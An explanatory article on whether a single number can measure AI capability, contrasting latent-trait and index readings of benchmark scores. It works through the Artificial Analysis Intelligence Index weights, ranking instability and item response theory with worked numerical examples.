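# Can a single number measure AI capability? Latent-variable and index readings of benchmark scores

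## Background: benchmark scores, hidden traits and indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item. In the simplest case, a model answers every item, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the model's score is the share it got right. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses twelve benchmarks. Most report such a share, but one deducts points for invented answers, and GDPval, a proxy for paid professional work, reports an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players by whom they have beaten. Zhu also treats each whole benchmark as one item, as the builders of some capability numbers do.

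The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) use an example with 100 models and 1,000 questions, which gives 100,000 ones and zeros. Averaging each row produces a leaderboard. Truong and Koyejo call this scoring, but not yet measuring, because it does not establish whether the averages correspond to some property of the models.

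Many readers of such tables want one number per model, and several organisations supply one. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical model to place AI models and benchmarks on a common scale. The company Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of benchmarks itself and combines each model's scores into the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

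With all three, it is natural to say that "model A is more capable than model B". Whether that means more than "A got the higher number" depends on how the number relates to the scores it is calculated from. Social scientists have studied this relation for more than a century, mostly with data about people.

### Constructs

Researchers cannot observe intelligence, depression or democracy directly, so they infer them from indicators. Psychologists look at which puzzles a child solves and how a patient answers questions about sleep and mood. Political scientists look at whether elections change governments and whether newspapers print criticism of ministers. Psychologists call the unobserved thing a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

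Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a teacher tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two quantities have no linear relation.) This correlation is enough if the test is used only to predict sweating, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, since it might equally measure academic ambition. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

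On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to observable things and to other constructs, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. Temperature is their model case. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury tracked this feeling and gave more consistent results than touch, since samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time. Eventually the kinetic theory of matter explained why mercury expands when heated. By then, the human sense of heat, which had been the original check on the thermometer, was of only minor importance.

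Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this idea to AI. He points out that users mostly care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular benchmark, because that ability decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. The ability to do mathematics is a construct. Statistical models represent a construct as a latent variable, which analysts cannot observe directly and must infer from the scores it is supposed to explain. But analysts can fit a latent variable to almost any table of scores, so they need an argument like Cronbach and Meehl's to show that it represents mathematical ability.

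### The reflective model: a trait causes the scores

Influenza causes fever, a cough and aching muscles, and lowering the fever with paracetamol does not cure the influenza. Many psychologists think of test scores in the same way, as effects of an underlying trait. In their view, a child's intelligence causes her to do well at both vocabulary and arithmetic, rather than the reverse. Edwards and Bagozzi give the usual term for such measures, which is "reflective", because they reflect the construct. Charles Spearman already assumed this causal direction in his 1904 study of intelligence tests, the first factor analysis. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, note that nearly all later work in factor analysis and item response theory has done the same.

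For one trait and several tests, the reflective model is

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is a test-taker's score on test i. The latent variable η (eta) is the test-taker's level of the trait, and it has no subscript i because the same trait underlies every test. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly the score on test i reflects the trait. The error εᵢ (epsilon) is everything else that affects that score, including luck, badly worded questions and skills that only this test requires. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) write the same equation, plus a constant for each item, for a personality test made for human adults. They describe the loading as the signal of the trait in the answers. They want researchers to test whether such an equation, fitted to people, also holds for AI models before assuming that it does.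 The constant disappears if the analyst first standardises the scores, which means shifting and rescaling each test's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. Zhu does this because an Elo rating and a percentage have no common unit.

The equation has a consequence that anyone can check against data. Take two tests, multiply their equations together and average over all test-takers. If η also has variance 1, and if the errors have nothing to do with η or with each other, every product containing an error averages to zero, and what remains is

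correlation of xᵢ and xⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the trait. Tests 1 and 2 must then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, tests 1 and 3 at 0.63, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.56. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from the trait, so the trait accounts for 81% of the variance on test 1 but only 49% on test 3. Analysts can observe the correlations but not the trait, so they work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. In this example, they calculate the square of the first loading as 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81.

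The step in which the error products vanish assumes local independence, which means that the scores are unrelated to one another once the latent variable is held fixed. Among models with exactly the same η, some will still do better than others on test 1, but knowing which ones should not help predict which ones do better on test 2. In the influenza example, fever and cough tend to occur together in the general population, but if influenza is the only thing that links them, they should not do so among patients who are equally ill with it.

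This can fail in several ways with AI benchmarks. Two benchmarks may share source material, use the same multiple-choice format, or have leaked onto the same web pages, from which some models learned the answers. Suppose such an overlap adds 0.10 to the correlation between tests 1 and 2, raising it to 0.82. An analyst who doesn't know about the overlap will attribute the extra correlation to the trait. Solving for the loadings as before will then give about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.66 instead of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Tests 1 and 2 will look like better measures of the trait than they are, and test 3 will look like a worse one.

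### The formative model: the scores make up the number

Socio-economic status, unlike influenza, is determined by its indicators. A person has high status because she is well educated, earns a good income and works in a respected occupation. If she loses her job, her status falls as a result. Indicators of this kind are usually called formative.

The sociologist Hubert Blalock seems to have been the first to separate the two directions, in the 1960s, but according to Bollen and Bauldry, researchers became widely aware of them through a 1991 article by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox. Bollen and Lennox challenged rules that test builders had long followed, including the rule that good indicators of one construct should correlate with each other. That rule is sound for symptoms of a construct but does not apply to ingredients, such as those of socio-economic status. Someone who applied it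 there might drop income because it does not correlate closely enough with education.

In its simplest form the formative model is

C = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where C is the composite, xᵢ is again the score on test i, wᵢ is the weight that the index builder gives to that test, and Σ means "add up over all the tests". A number of this kind is an index: it comes from chosen ingredients by a stated rule, and its meaning depends on both. There is no ε in the equation. The individual scores may be noisy, since a second run of a benchmark can come out a little differently, but given the scores and the weights, C is exact. It cannot miss its target, because it has no target apart from the sum itself.

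Bollen and Bauldry think the word "formative" has been used for two different things, and the difference affects how much a researcher can claim for an index. In the first, the ingredients cause a latent variable without fully determining it. If socio-economic status means a person's overall standing in society, then education, income and occupation affect it, but so do other influences, so the equation needs an error term. The coefficients are then facts about the world, and they should be the same whichever consequence of status a researcher studies. In the second, a composite, the weights are a convention, the ingredients need not share a concept, and the choice of ingredients is partly a matter of taste. An average of benchmark scores is arithmetically a composite, and anyone who claims it is more than that has to say what latent variable the scores cause.

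A plain average over all of a benchmark's questions gives more weight to subjects with more questions, even if nobody chose those weights. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering school and professional subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry. A model that is 10 percentage points better than its rival at law and 30 points worse at chemistry comes out about 85 questions ahead on the two subjects together. Sühr and colleagues see no reason, before looking at any data, why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence, and it is hard to think of one. The number of questions probably reflects how many were available.

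The components of a composite can be positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated. Each will usually correlate with the total anyway, because the total contains it. For example, three unrelated tests each correlate 0.58 with their own average. A high correlation between a benchmark and an index that includes it is therefore weak evidence that the index measures a trait.

### Dropped tests, unrelated tests and training on the test

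Benchmarks are retired, often because the best models have reached the top scores, so anyone who maintains a capability number has to decide how to handle the loss of a test. Under the reflective model, losing one should change little. In the example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the plain average of the three tests correlates 0.92 with the trait, and so does the average of the first two. Losing the strongest test instead lowers the correlation to 0.85, but the remaining tests still estimate the same η, only with more noise. Bollen and Bauldry describe reflective indicators of similar quality as interchangeable.

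Their example of a formative number is social interaction, which a researcher might calculate from time spent with friends, family, strangers and co-workers. Leaving out co-workers gives a different quantity. Likewise, if an index averages three unrelated benchmarks and one is retired, the average of the remaining two correlates only 0.82 with the old index, and a model's rank may change even though the model hasn't. An index builder can splice the old series to the new one, as statisticians do with consumer prices, but the spliced series doesn't measure the same thing throughout.

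Kearns argues that if two benchmarks, such as MATH and FrontierMath, both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should tend to be above average on the other. If the scores don't correlate, at least one of the benchmarks is a poor measure of the skill, or the skill is really two skills. The correlation can also disappear when nearly every model scores close to 100% on a test, because the scores then vary too little to correlate with anything. Kearns adds that MATH should correlate better with FrontierMath than with a history quiz. Otherwise, the two benchmarks would give no grounds for distinguishing mathematical ability from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

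The components of an index need not correlate with one another. Bollen and Bauldry give an example using answers from 483 people in an American social survey. Being ill enough to see a doctor in the past year was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with having been in hospital or disabled in the four years before that, and a hospital stay or disability in the past year correlated at −0.23 with one in those earlier years. All three plainly affect how healthy a person feels. By contrast, people's rating of their own health and their satisfaction with it look much more like effects of a single underlying perception, and these correlated at 0.56.

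The readings differ most when a developer trains a model on one of the tests. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching, the equivalent in schools. If coaching improves a pupil's thinking in class as well as the test result, the test is working as intended, but if it improves only the test result, the test is a poor measure of thinking.

Suppose, in the earlier example with three tests, that a developer trains a model on questions much like those of test 1, and its score there rises by one standard deviation while the other two scores stay the same. An increase in the trait large enough to cause that gain would also have raised test 2 by about 0.9 of a standard deviation and test 3 by about 0.8. On the reflective reading, the gain therefore belongs to ε₁, the part of the score specific to test 1, and the trait η has not changed, as in the paracetamol case. The plain average of the three scores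 still rises by a third of a standard deviation, so it is now too high as an estimate of the trait. It is correct as an index, because the index is defined as that average. Anyone who dislikes that result either objects to the choice of tests or was reading the index as a measure of a trait.

Real training will often fall somewhere in between. Practice on competition problems may teach a model some tricks that work only on those problems and some mathematics that carries over to other tests. In that case, scores on the other tests also rise, but by less than the loadings predict.

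### One number, either reading

The formula behind a published number may not show whether the number is an estimate of a hidden trait or an index, because both can use the same formula. An analyst estimates η by combining the scores, and for the linear model above the standard methods are weighted sums. Thurstone's regression method, which Zhu uses, weights each test in proportion to λᵢ/(1 − λᵢ²), so a test counts for more the stronger its signal and the smaller its error. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three tests get about 57%, 27% and 16% of the total weight. A committee that doesn't use a latent-variable model could choose the same weights because its members think test 1 covers the most useful work. Its index would rank every model exactly as the analyst's estimates do, although only the analyst claims to have estimated a trait.

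Latent-variable models can also serve the modest purpose of summarizing scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services. To adjust prices for quality, it uses a latent-variable model from educational measurement to estimate one capability number per AI model from scores on many benchmarks, and it describes the estimator as "an aggregator of characteristics". The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, but neither affects the price index. An aggregator may well be enough for adjusting prices. Cronbach and Meehl left room for this view in 1955. They wrote that a researcher who treats the factors in a table of test scores as real dimensions of people accepts a heavy burden of proof, but that one can also use factors as a convenient frame of reference and judge them by how many inferences they support.

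Correlations can rule some things out. With three tests, almost any set of positive correlations will yield loadings of some kind, so the reflective model is hardly at risk. A fourth test changes that. Give it a loading of 0.6, and it must correlate 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the other three. Now split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs. There are three ways to do it, and all of them must give the same product:

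0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Formative indicators don't have to satisfy these equalities. Bollen and Bauldry used the equalities to test models of their survey data. The model that treated all five health questions as symptoms clearly failed (a chi-square of 38.8 on 5 degrees of freedom, where a value near 5 would indicate a good fit). A mixed model, with the doctor and hospital questions as causes of perceived health and the two self-ratings as its symptoms, fitted well (1.7 on 2 degrees of freedom).

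Even passing the test would not have shown that the five questions were symptoms, because other arrangements of causes can produce the same correlations. Bollen and Bauldry say outright that no definitive statistical test separates indicators that a latent variable causes from indicators that cause it. Benchmark scores might rise and fall together because of a single ability, or because larger models with more training do better at many unrelated things. The components of a pure index can also rise and fall together. Bollen and Bauldry instead suggest a thought experiment, which is to imagine that the latent variable changes and ask whether all the indicators would change too, then imagine that one indicator changes and ask whether the latent variable would. For perceived health, these changes can only be imagined, but AI developers retrain their models all the time, so for a capability number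 researchers can check which scores actually changed.

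## Capability indices with fixed weights

Someone who builds an index need not believe in a hidden trait, but must decide which tests to include, how to put their scores on a common scale, how much weight to give each test, and how to combine the results. On the formative model, those decisions determine what the number means. Some organisations use a statistical model to estimate the weights from the data, but Artificial Analysis fixes the weights of its Intelligence Index in advance, so readers can trace how the total is calculated from the test results.

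### From test results to a total

Artificial Analysis introduced the current version, 5.0.1, in November 2026. It has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: office projects lasting several weeks | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA: workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
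| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf: questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0: work through a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: research tasks on the command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset: research-level physics | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience: factual recall (10%) and not inventing answers (5%) | 3,000 | 15% |
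| General | HLE-Diamond: difficult exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Eight of the nine tests already produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, because much of its grading consists of AI judges comparing two models' work on the same task. To turn the rating into a percentage, Artificial Analysis calculates

(Elo − 500) / 2000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25%, and one of 1,500 becomes 50%.

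This step affects how much the test counts. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about 85 Elo points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with that lead would win about 62% of comparisons. Dividing the lead by 2,000 converts it to 4.25 percentage points, and the 15% weight reduces that to 0.64 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.28 points, although the table would still show a weight of 15%.

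An Elo rating also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of language models, warns that the published rating can change afterwards, so readers who use it to recalculate a model's total may not get the official one.

The weights do not depend on how many questions a test contains. One CritPt physics problem counts for 0.25 points on the index, 75 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question, which counts for 0.0033 points for accuracy. In a plain average over all questions, the factual questions would far outweigh the physics, as law outweighs chemistry in MMLU. With fixed weights, the index's designers at least decide how much physics should count.

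The last step is to add the weighted category scores into a total. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Their mean is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The total alone does not show that the model's score for knowledge work is about three times its score for science.

### How the same scores can give different rankings

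Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and model B scores 70 and 78. With equal weights, A is ahead, 75 to 74. If mathematics counts for 40% and coding for 60%, B is ahead, 74.8 to 72. B is also ahead with equal weights if the index uses the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. B then gets 73.9 and A gets 73.5, because A's scores are further apart and, for the same arithmetic average, a wider gap gives a lower geometric mean.

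A scores 20 points higher than B in mathematics and 18 points lower in coding. If mathematics has weight w and coding has weight 1 − w, the two tie when 20w = 18(1 − w), or w ≈ 47.4%. A leads under equal weights, but moving three percentage points of weight from mathematics to coding would put B ahead, and few people could defend their choice of weights that precisely.

Rescaling can have the same effect. Some index builders set the worst score on each test to 0 and the best to 100 to make tests with different ranges comparable. Suppose the mathematics scores of all the models in the table run from 10 to 90 and their coding scores from 50 to 80. After rescaling, A has 100 in mathematics and 33 in coding, and B has 75 and 93. The equal-weight means are now 67 and 84, a large lead for B. Each coding point now counts for more because the models differ less in coding. Adding one model with a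 very low coding score would widen that range and remove much of the extra weight.

These choices affect which of two models ranks higher only when the models have different strengths, which is common among the best ones. A model that beats another on every test stays ahead under any positive weights. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on version 4.3 of its index. Fable was better at AA-Briefcase and at SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra was better at Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. Moving enough weight from the first pair of tests to the second would put Astra ahead, and the reverse would put Fable ahead.

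### When the index changes and the model does not

At the end of 2025, the best models scored 73 on the Artificial Analysis index. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0, released in January 2026, lowered the top scores to 50 or below. By August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The highest score on version 4.3 in September was 53, and in October a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, led version 5 with 58. Because the index changed between these scores, plotting them as a single series would misleadingly suggest that AI got worse over the year.

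Individual models' scores moved in the same way. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, both in September 2026. Its score has since risen to 57, according to Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

Most of the September fall comes from replacing easy tests with hard ones. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the best models had reached the top of the scale, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Astra got 33.2% on GDP.pdf, which then had a weight of 10%, so the test contributed 3.3 of a possible 10 points to its score. At the same weight, a test on which Astra got above 90% would have contributed more than 9 points.

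The new version lowered models' scores by different amounts, so it changed how they compare with each other. Claude Opus 5 fell 12 points, from 63 to 51, while Astra fell 8, so Opus went from 2 points ahead of Astra to 2 points behind. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 4 points on version 4.2 to 6 points on version 4.3 a few days later. The new version of Terminal-Bench, on which Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%, accounts for 1.9 of those 6 points.

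On version 4.3, the best model whose developer publishes its weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5 the gap was 12 points, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report attributes the wider gap to developers having tuned their models to public questions, because version 5 raised the share of the index that rests on private questions or answers from 45% to 60%. That may be right, but version 5 also replaced several tests and shifted weight towards long practical tasks, so the wider gap could equally come from what the tests cover.

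Artificial Analysis has good reasons to revise its index, since tests that every leading model passes cannot distinguish between those models, and developers can train on questions that stay public for long. The company said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major model launches, then decided that the frontier was moving too fast to wait. But revisions make it harder to follow progress over years. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, stopped using the index in November 2026 because version 5 covered only the newest models and could no longer show progress from 2023 onward. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index, which estimates capability with a statistical model instead of fixed weights.

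### Why more variety makes rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that a wider range of tests makes an index less robust, even though each test then counts for less. They treat a benchmark made of several tasks as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others rank the models on each task and combine the ranks.

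The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule based on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. One of the conditions is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third. Averaging ranks violates it. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A wins. If two more models enter that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth place on that task and its average rank becomes 2. B now wins with 1.67, even though A's and B's own scores are the same as before.

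Averaging scores avoids this problem, but the result then depends on each task's scale. If noise in the answer key moves all the scores on one task closer together, that task has less influence on the average, even though the models keep their order on it.

Zhang and Hardt measured how much model rankings differ across a benchmark's tasks, and how much the overall ranking shifts under changes that ought to be irrelevant. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, the overall ranking was less stable when the task rankings differed more. This fits the arithmetic above. If every task ranks the models in the same order, the weights cannot change the overall ranking, and the more the task rankings differ, the more the result depends on the weights.

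An index need not avoid variety. A benchmark whose tasks all rank models the same way is stable partly because most of those tasks add no information about the ranking. But a builder who wants to cover many kinds of work should expect close rankings to be fragile. This seems to apply to version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, since no model leads on all nine tests.

### Equal weights from a theory of human abilities

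*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its measure uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological theory that summarises decades of factor analysis of human test scores and divides human cognition into broad abilities. The paper derives ten domains from this theory, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

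GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 57%. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, 4 for visual processing, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

The theory gives a reason to keep these abilities separate, but not to count them equally. In Carroll's own analyses, reasoning was much more closely tied to general intelligence than speed was, so weights taken from the theory would probably be unequal. The division into domains also sets weights indirectly. Memory has three of the ten domains and reasoning has one, so memory counts for 30% of the total and reasoning for 10%. Someone who wanted a system only for written work might leave out vision, hearing and speed, which would raise GPT-5's score to 63%.

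Sühr and colleagues warn against assuming that a structure found in people also holds for AI, and their warning applies here too. Language models in 2025 normally combined perfect marks in mathematics with an inability to form new memories, which in a person would be a rare neurological condition.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they weight domains equally to prioritise breadth, which is a reasonable aim but a value judgement. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by its inability to store memories. An arithmetic mean allows this because high scores in nine domains can offset a zero in the tenth.

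The United Nations Development Programme faced the same problem with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. The programme gives the three equal weight and presents this as a value judgement that they matter equally. Until 2010 it used the arithmetic mean, so a country with 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income got 0.70, the same as a country with 0.7 for all three. In 2010 it switched to the geometric mean, which gives the uneven country only 0.62.

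The new formula also involves value judgements. Because it uses a geometric mean, a small rise in income counts for more, relative to a gain in life expectancy, when a country's income score is lower. The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the index therefore puts a lower money value on an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones. Probably no one at the programme intended this.

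The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores on the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* is zero, because one of the scores is zero. GPT-4's is also zero, so the geometric mean doesn't show the large improvement between the two models. Whether 57% or zero is the better summary of GPT-5 depends on whether a system without long-term memory is about halfway to matching an educated adult or has not yet met a basic requirement, which can't be determined from the ten scores.

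### Letting the purpose fix the weights

An index is arbitrary only if nobody has said what it is for. Statistical offices weight a consumer price index by what households spend, so bread counts for more than saffron. The index doesn't require a hidden trait that causes all prices. Its weights can be factually wrong if households spend differently from what the office assumed.

The rank reversal looks less troubling when the weights reflect a purpose. For a company whose work is 60% coding and 40% mathematics, and which benefits in proportion to the scores, B is the better choice. For a company with the opposite mix, A is better, 78 to 73.2. The purpose can also determine the formula. Suppose the scores are success rates, and each job needs both a correct calculation and a working program. If failures on the two parts are independent, A completes 90% × 60% = 54% of jobs and B completes 70%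 × 78% = 54.6%. Multiplying the scores is then the right formula, and it gives the same ranking as the geometric mean.

Artificial Analysis builds some indices on this principle, including one each for finance, law and medicine. It weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's tasks, drawing on a classification of work activities. AutomationBench counts for 35% of the index for strategy and operations, 5% of the legal index and 0% of the engineering index. A law firm could dispute the 5% with a record of what its staff do.

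The purpose of the general Intelligence Index is less clear. Artificial Analysis describes it as a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence", and it probably does help someone make a first shortlist of models. But hardly anyone's work is one quarter science and one quarter coding, so a buyer choosing between models a point or two apart would do better to reweight the published components to fit their own work.

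Even an index with a clear purpose can depend on assumptions about traits. The legal index uses HLE-Diamond to cover statutory interpretation, and the finance index uses it to cover valuation. This works only if difficult exam questions draw on a reasoning ability that lawyers' and accountants' tasks also need, and choosing the right weights doesn't show that they do.

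## Item response theory: estimating ability and difficulty from single questions

Artificial Analysis decides how much each test counts, but a percentage score on a test usually gives every question equal credit, whether nearly all models solve it or only one does. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses a single table of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability on the same scale. It is a reflective approach because it assumes that ability causes the answers.

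### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which goes back to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

P = σ(θ − b)

where θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The link function σ, called the logistic function, is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It turns any gap between ability and difficulty, however large, into a number between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

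Suppose an AI model has ability θ = 1 and three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2. Ability minus difficulty is then 2, 1 and −1, which gives the model a 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27 chance of answering correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by e, or about 2.7. Treating every unit as an equal gain in capability would need a separate argument.

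Suppose two models each get 50% of their questions right, but the first answered questions of difficulty 0 and the second answered questions of difficulty 2. Their estimated abilities are then 0 and 2. The Rasch model predicts that the second would get 88% of the first one's questions right, and that the first would get only 12% of the second one's right. The two scores alone can't show that one set is harder, so estimating the difficulties requires other models that have answered questions from both sets.

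The second model's odds of success are 7.4 times the first's on any question. At difficulty 0 the odds are 1 for the first model and 7.4 for the second, and at difficulty 2 they are 0.135 and 1. Rasch called this consistency across questions specific objectivity, and Truong and Koyejo explain that his followers consider it a requirement for any real measurement.

If all models answer the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as accuracy does, because its ability estimate depends only on how many questions a model got right, not on which ones. The two rankings can differ when models answer different questions. In the simulations of *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), plain averages went wrong most when many scores were missing and the questions differed widely in difficulty.

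Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on real answers in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, using 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. From each dataset they drew 50 easy and 50 hard sets of 100 questions, and scored one model whose answers they had not used to estimate the difficulties. The range of Rasch estimates from these sets included the ability estimated from the full dataset, while the average scores often missed it by a wide margin.

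### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every question. The two-parameter model drops this assumption:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The new parameter a is the question's discrimination, or slope. Suppose a question has difficulty 0 and two models have abilities of −1 and 1. If a = 0.5, their chances of success are 38% and 62%. If a = 2, they are 12% and 88%, so the answers separate the two models much better. Discrimination corresponds to the loading λ in the linear model. Questions with a steeper slope count for more in the estimate of ability, so two models with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates.

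In practice, ranking models by estimated ability instead of plain score often changes their order little. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared plain scores with abilities estimated by the two-parameter model on several safety benchmarks and found rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. The spacing between models changed more. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Those differences depend on the few questions that such models still fail.

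On a multiple-choice test, even a very weak model gets some questions right by guessing. The three-parameter model adds a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

For a question with four options, c might be 0.25. A model with θ = 1 then has a 45% chance of correctly answering a question with a = 1 and b = 2, compared with 27% if c were 0. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance, so b is no longer the ability at which the chance is 50%.

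Researchers disagree about which IRT model suits AI data. Truong and colleagues found that the two- and three-parameter models predicted answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few test-takers to estimate the extra parameters. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal slopes on all eight benchmarks, but adding a guessing floor helped on at most one.

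### Estimating everything from one table

Suppose an analyst already knows that three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and a model gets the first two right and the third wrong. For any guess at θ, the analyst can calculate how probable this result is by multiplying the chances of the three answers:

- for θ = 0, 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.32
- for θ = 1, 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.47
- for θ = 2, 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.42

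The result is most probable at about θ = 1.2, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Multiplying the chances is correct only if the questions are locally independent.

Usually the analyst knows neither the abilities nor the difficulties. In a common method, described by Truong and colleagues, the analyst starts with guessed difficulties and works out which abilities are plausible for each model, given its answers. The analyst then chooses the difficulties that make the whole table of answers most probable, given those abilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. With 100 AI models and 1,000 questions, there are 100,000 answers from which to estimate 1,100 unknowns in the Rasch model or 3,100 in the three-parameter model. Once the analyst has the question parameters, estimating a new model's ability takes only the simpler calculation above.

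A model that answers every question correctly has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because a higher ability θ always makes a perfect score more probable. Analysts therefore add a prior, an assumption about how likely each ability is before seeing any answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Researchers also have to choose where zero is on the scale. The answers can't determine it, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps unchanged. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, set the average ability of their 114 models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1, so an ability of 0 means average for that group. In a study with stronger models, the same model would get a lower number, and the same questions would look easier relative to the average.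 Abilities from different studies are comparable only if the studies share some models or questions that link their scales.

### Informative questions and adaptive testing

An evaluator learns little from a question that a model is almost certain to get right. For the two-parameter model, statisticians measure how much a question contributes to the estimate of ability by its Fisher information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

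A question's information is largest when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, so the best questions are those whose difficulty matches the model's ability. Doubling the slope a quadruples the maximum information. For a model with θ = 1 and questions with a = 1, a question of difficulty 1 provides information of 0.25, while one of difficulty −3 provides only 0.018.

Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. Forty questions of difficulty 1 give a total of 10 and a standard error of 0.32. The evaluator would need about 570 questions of difficulty −3 to reach the same precision.

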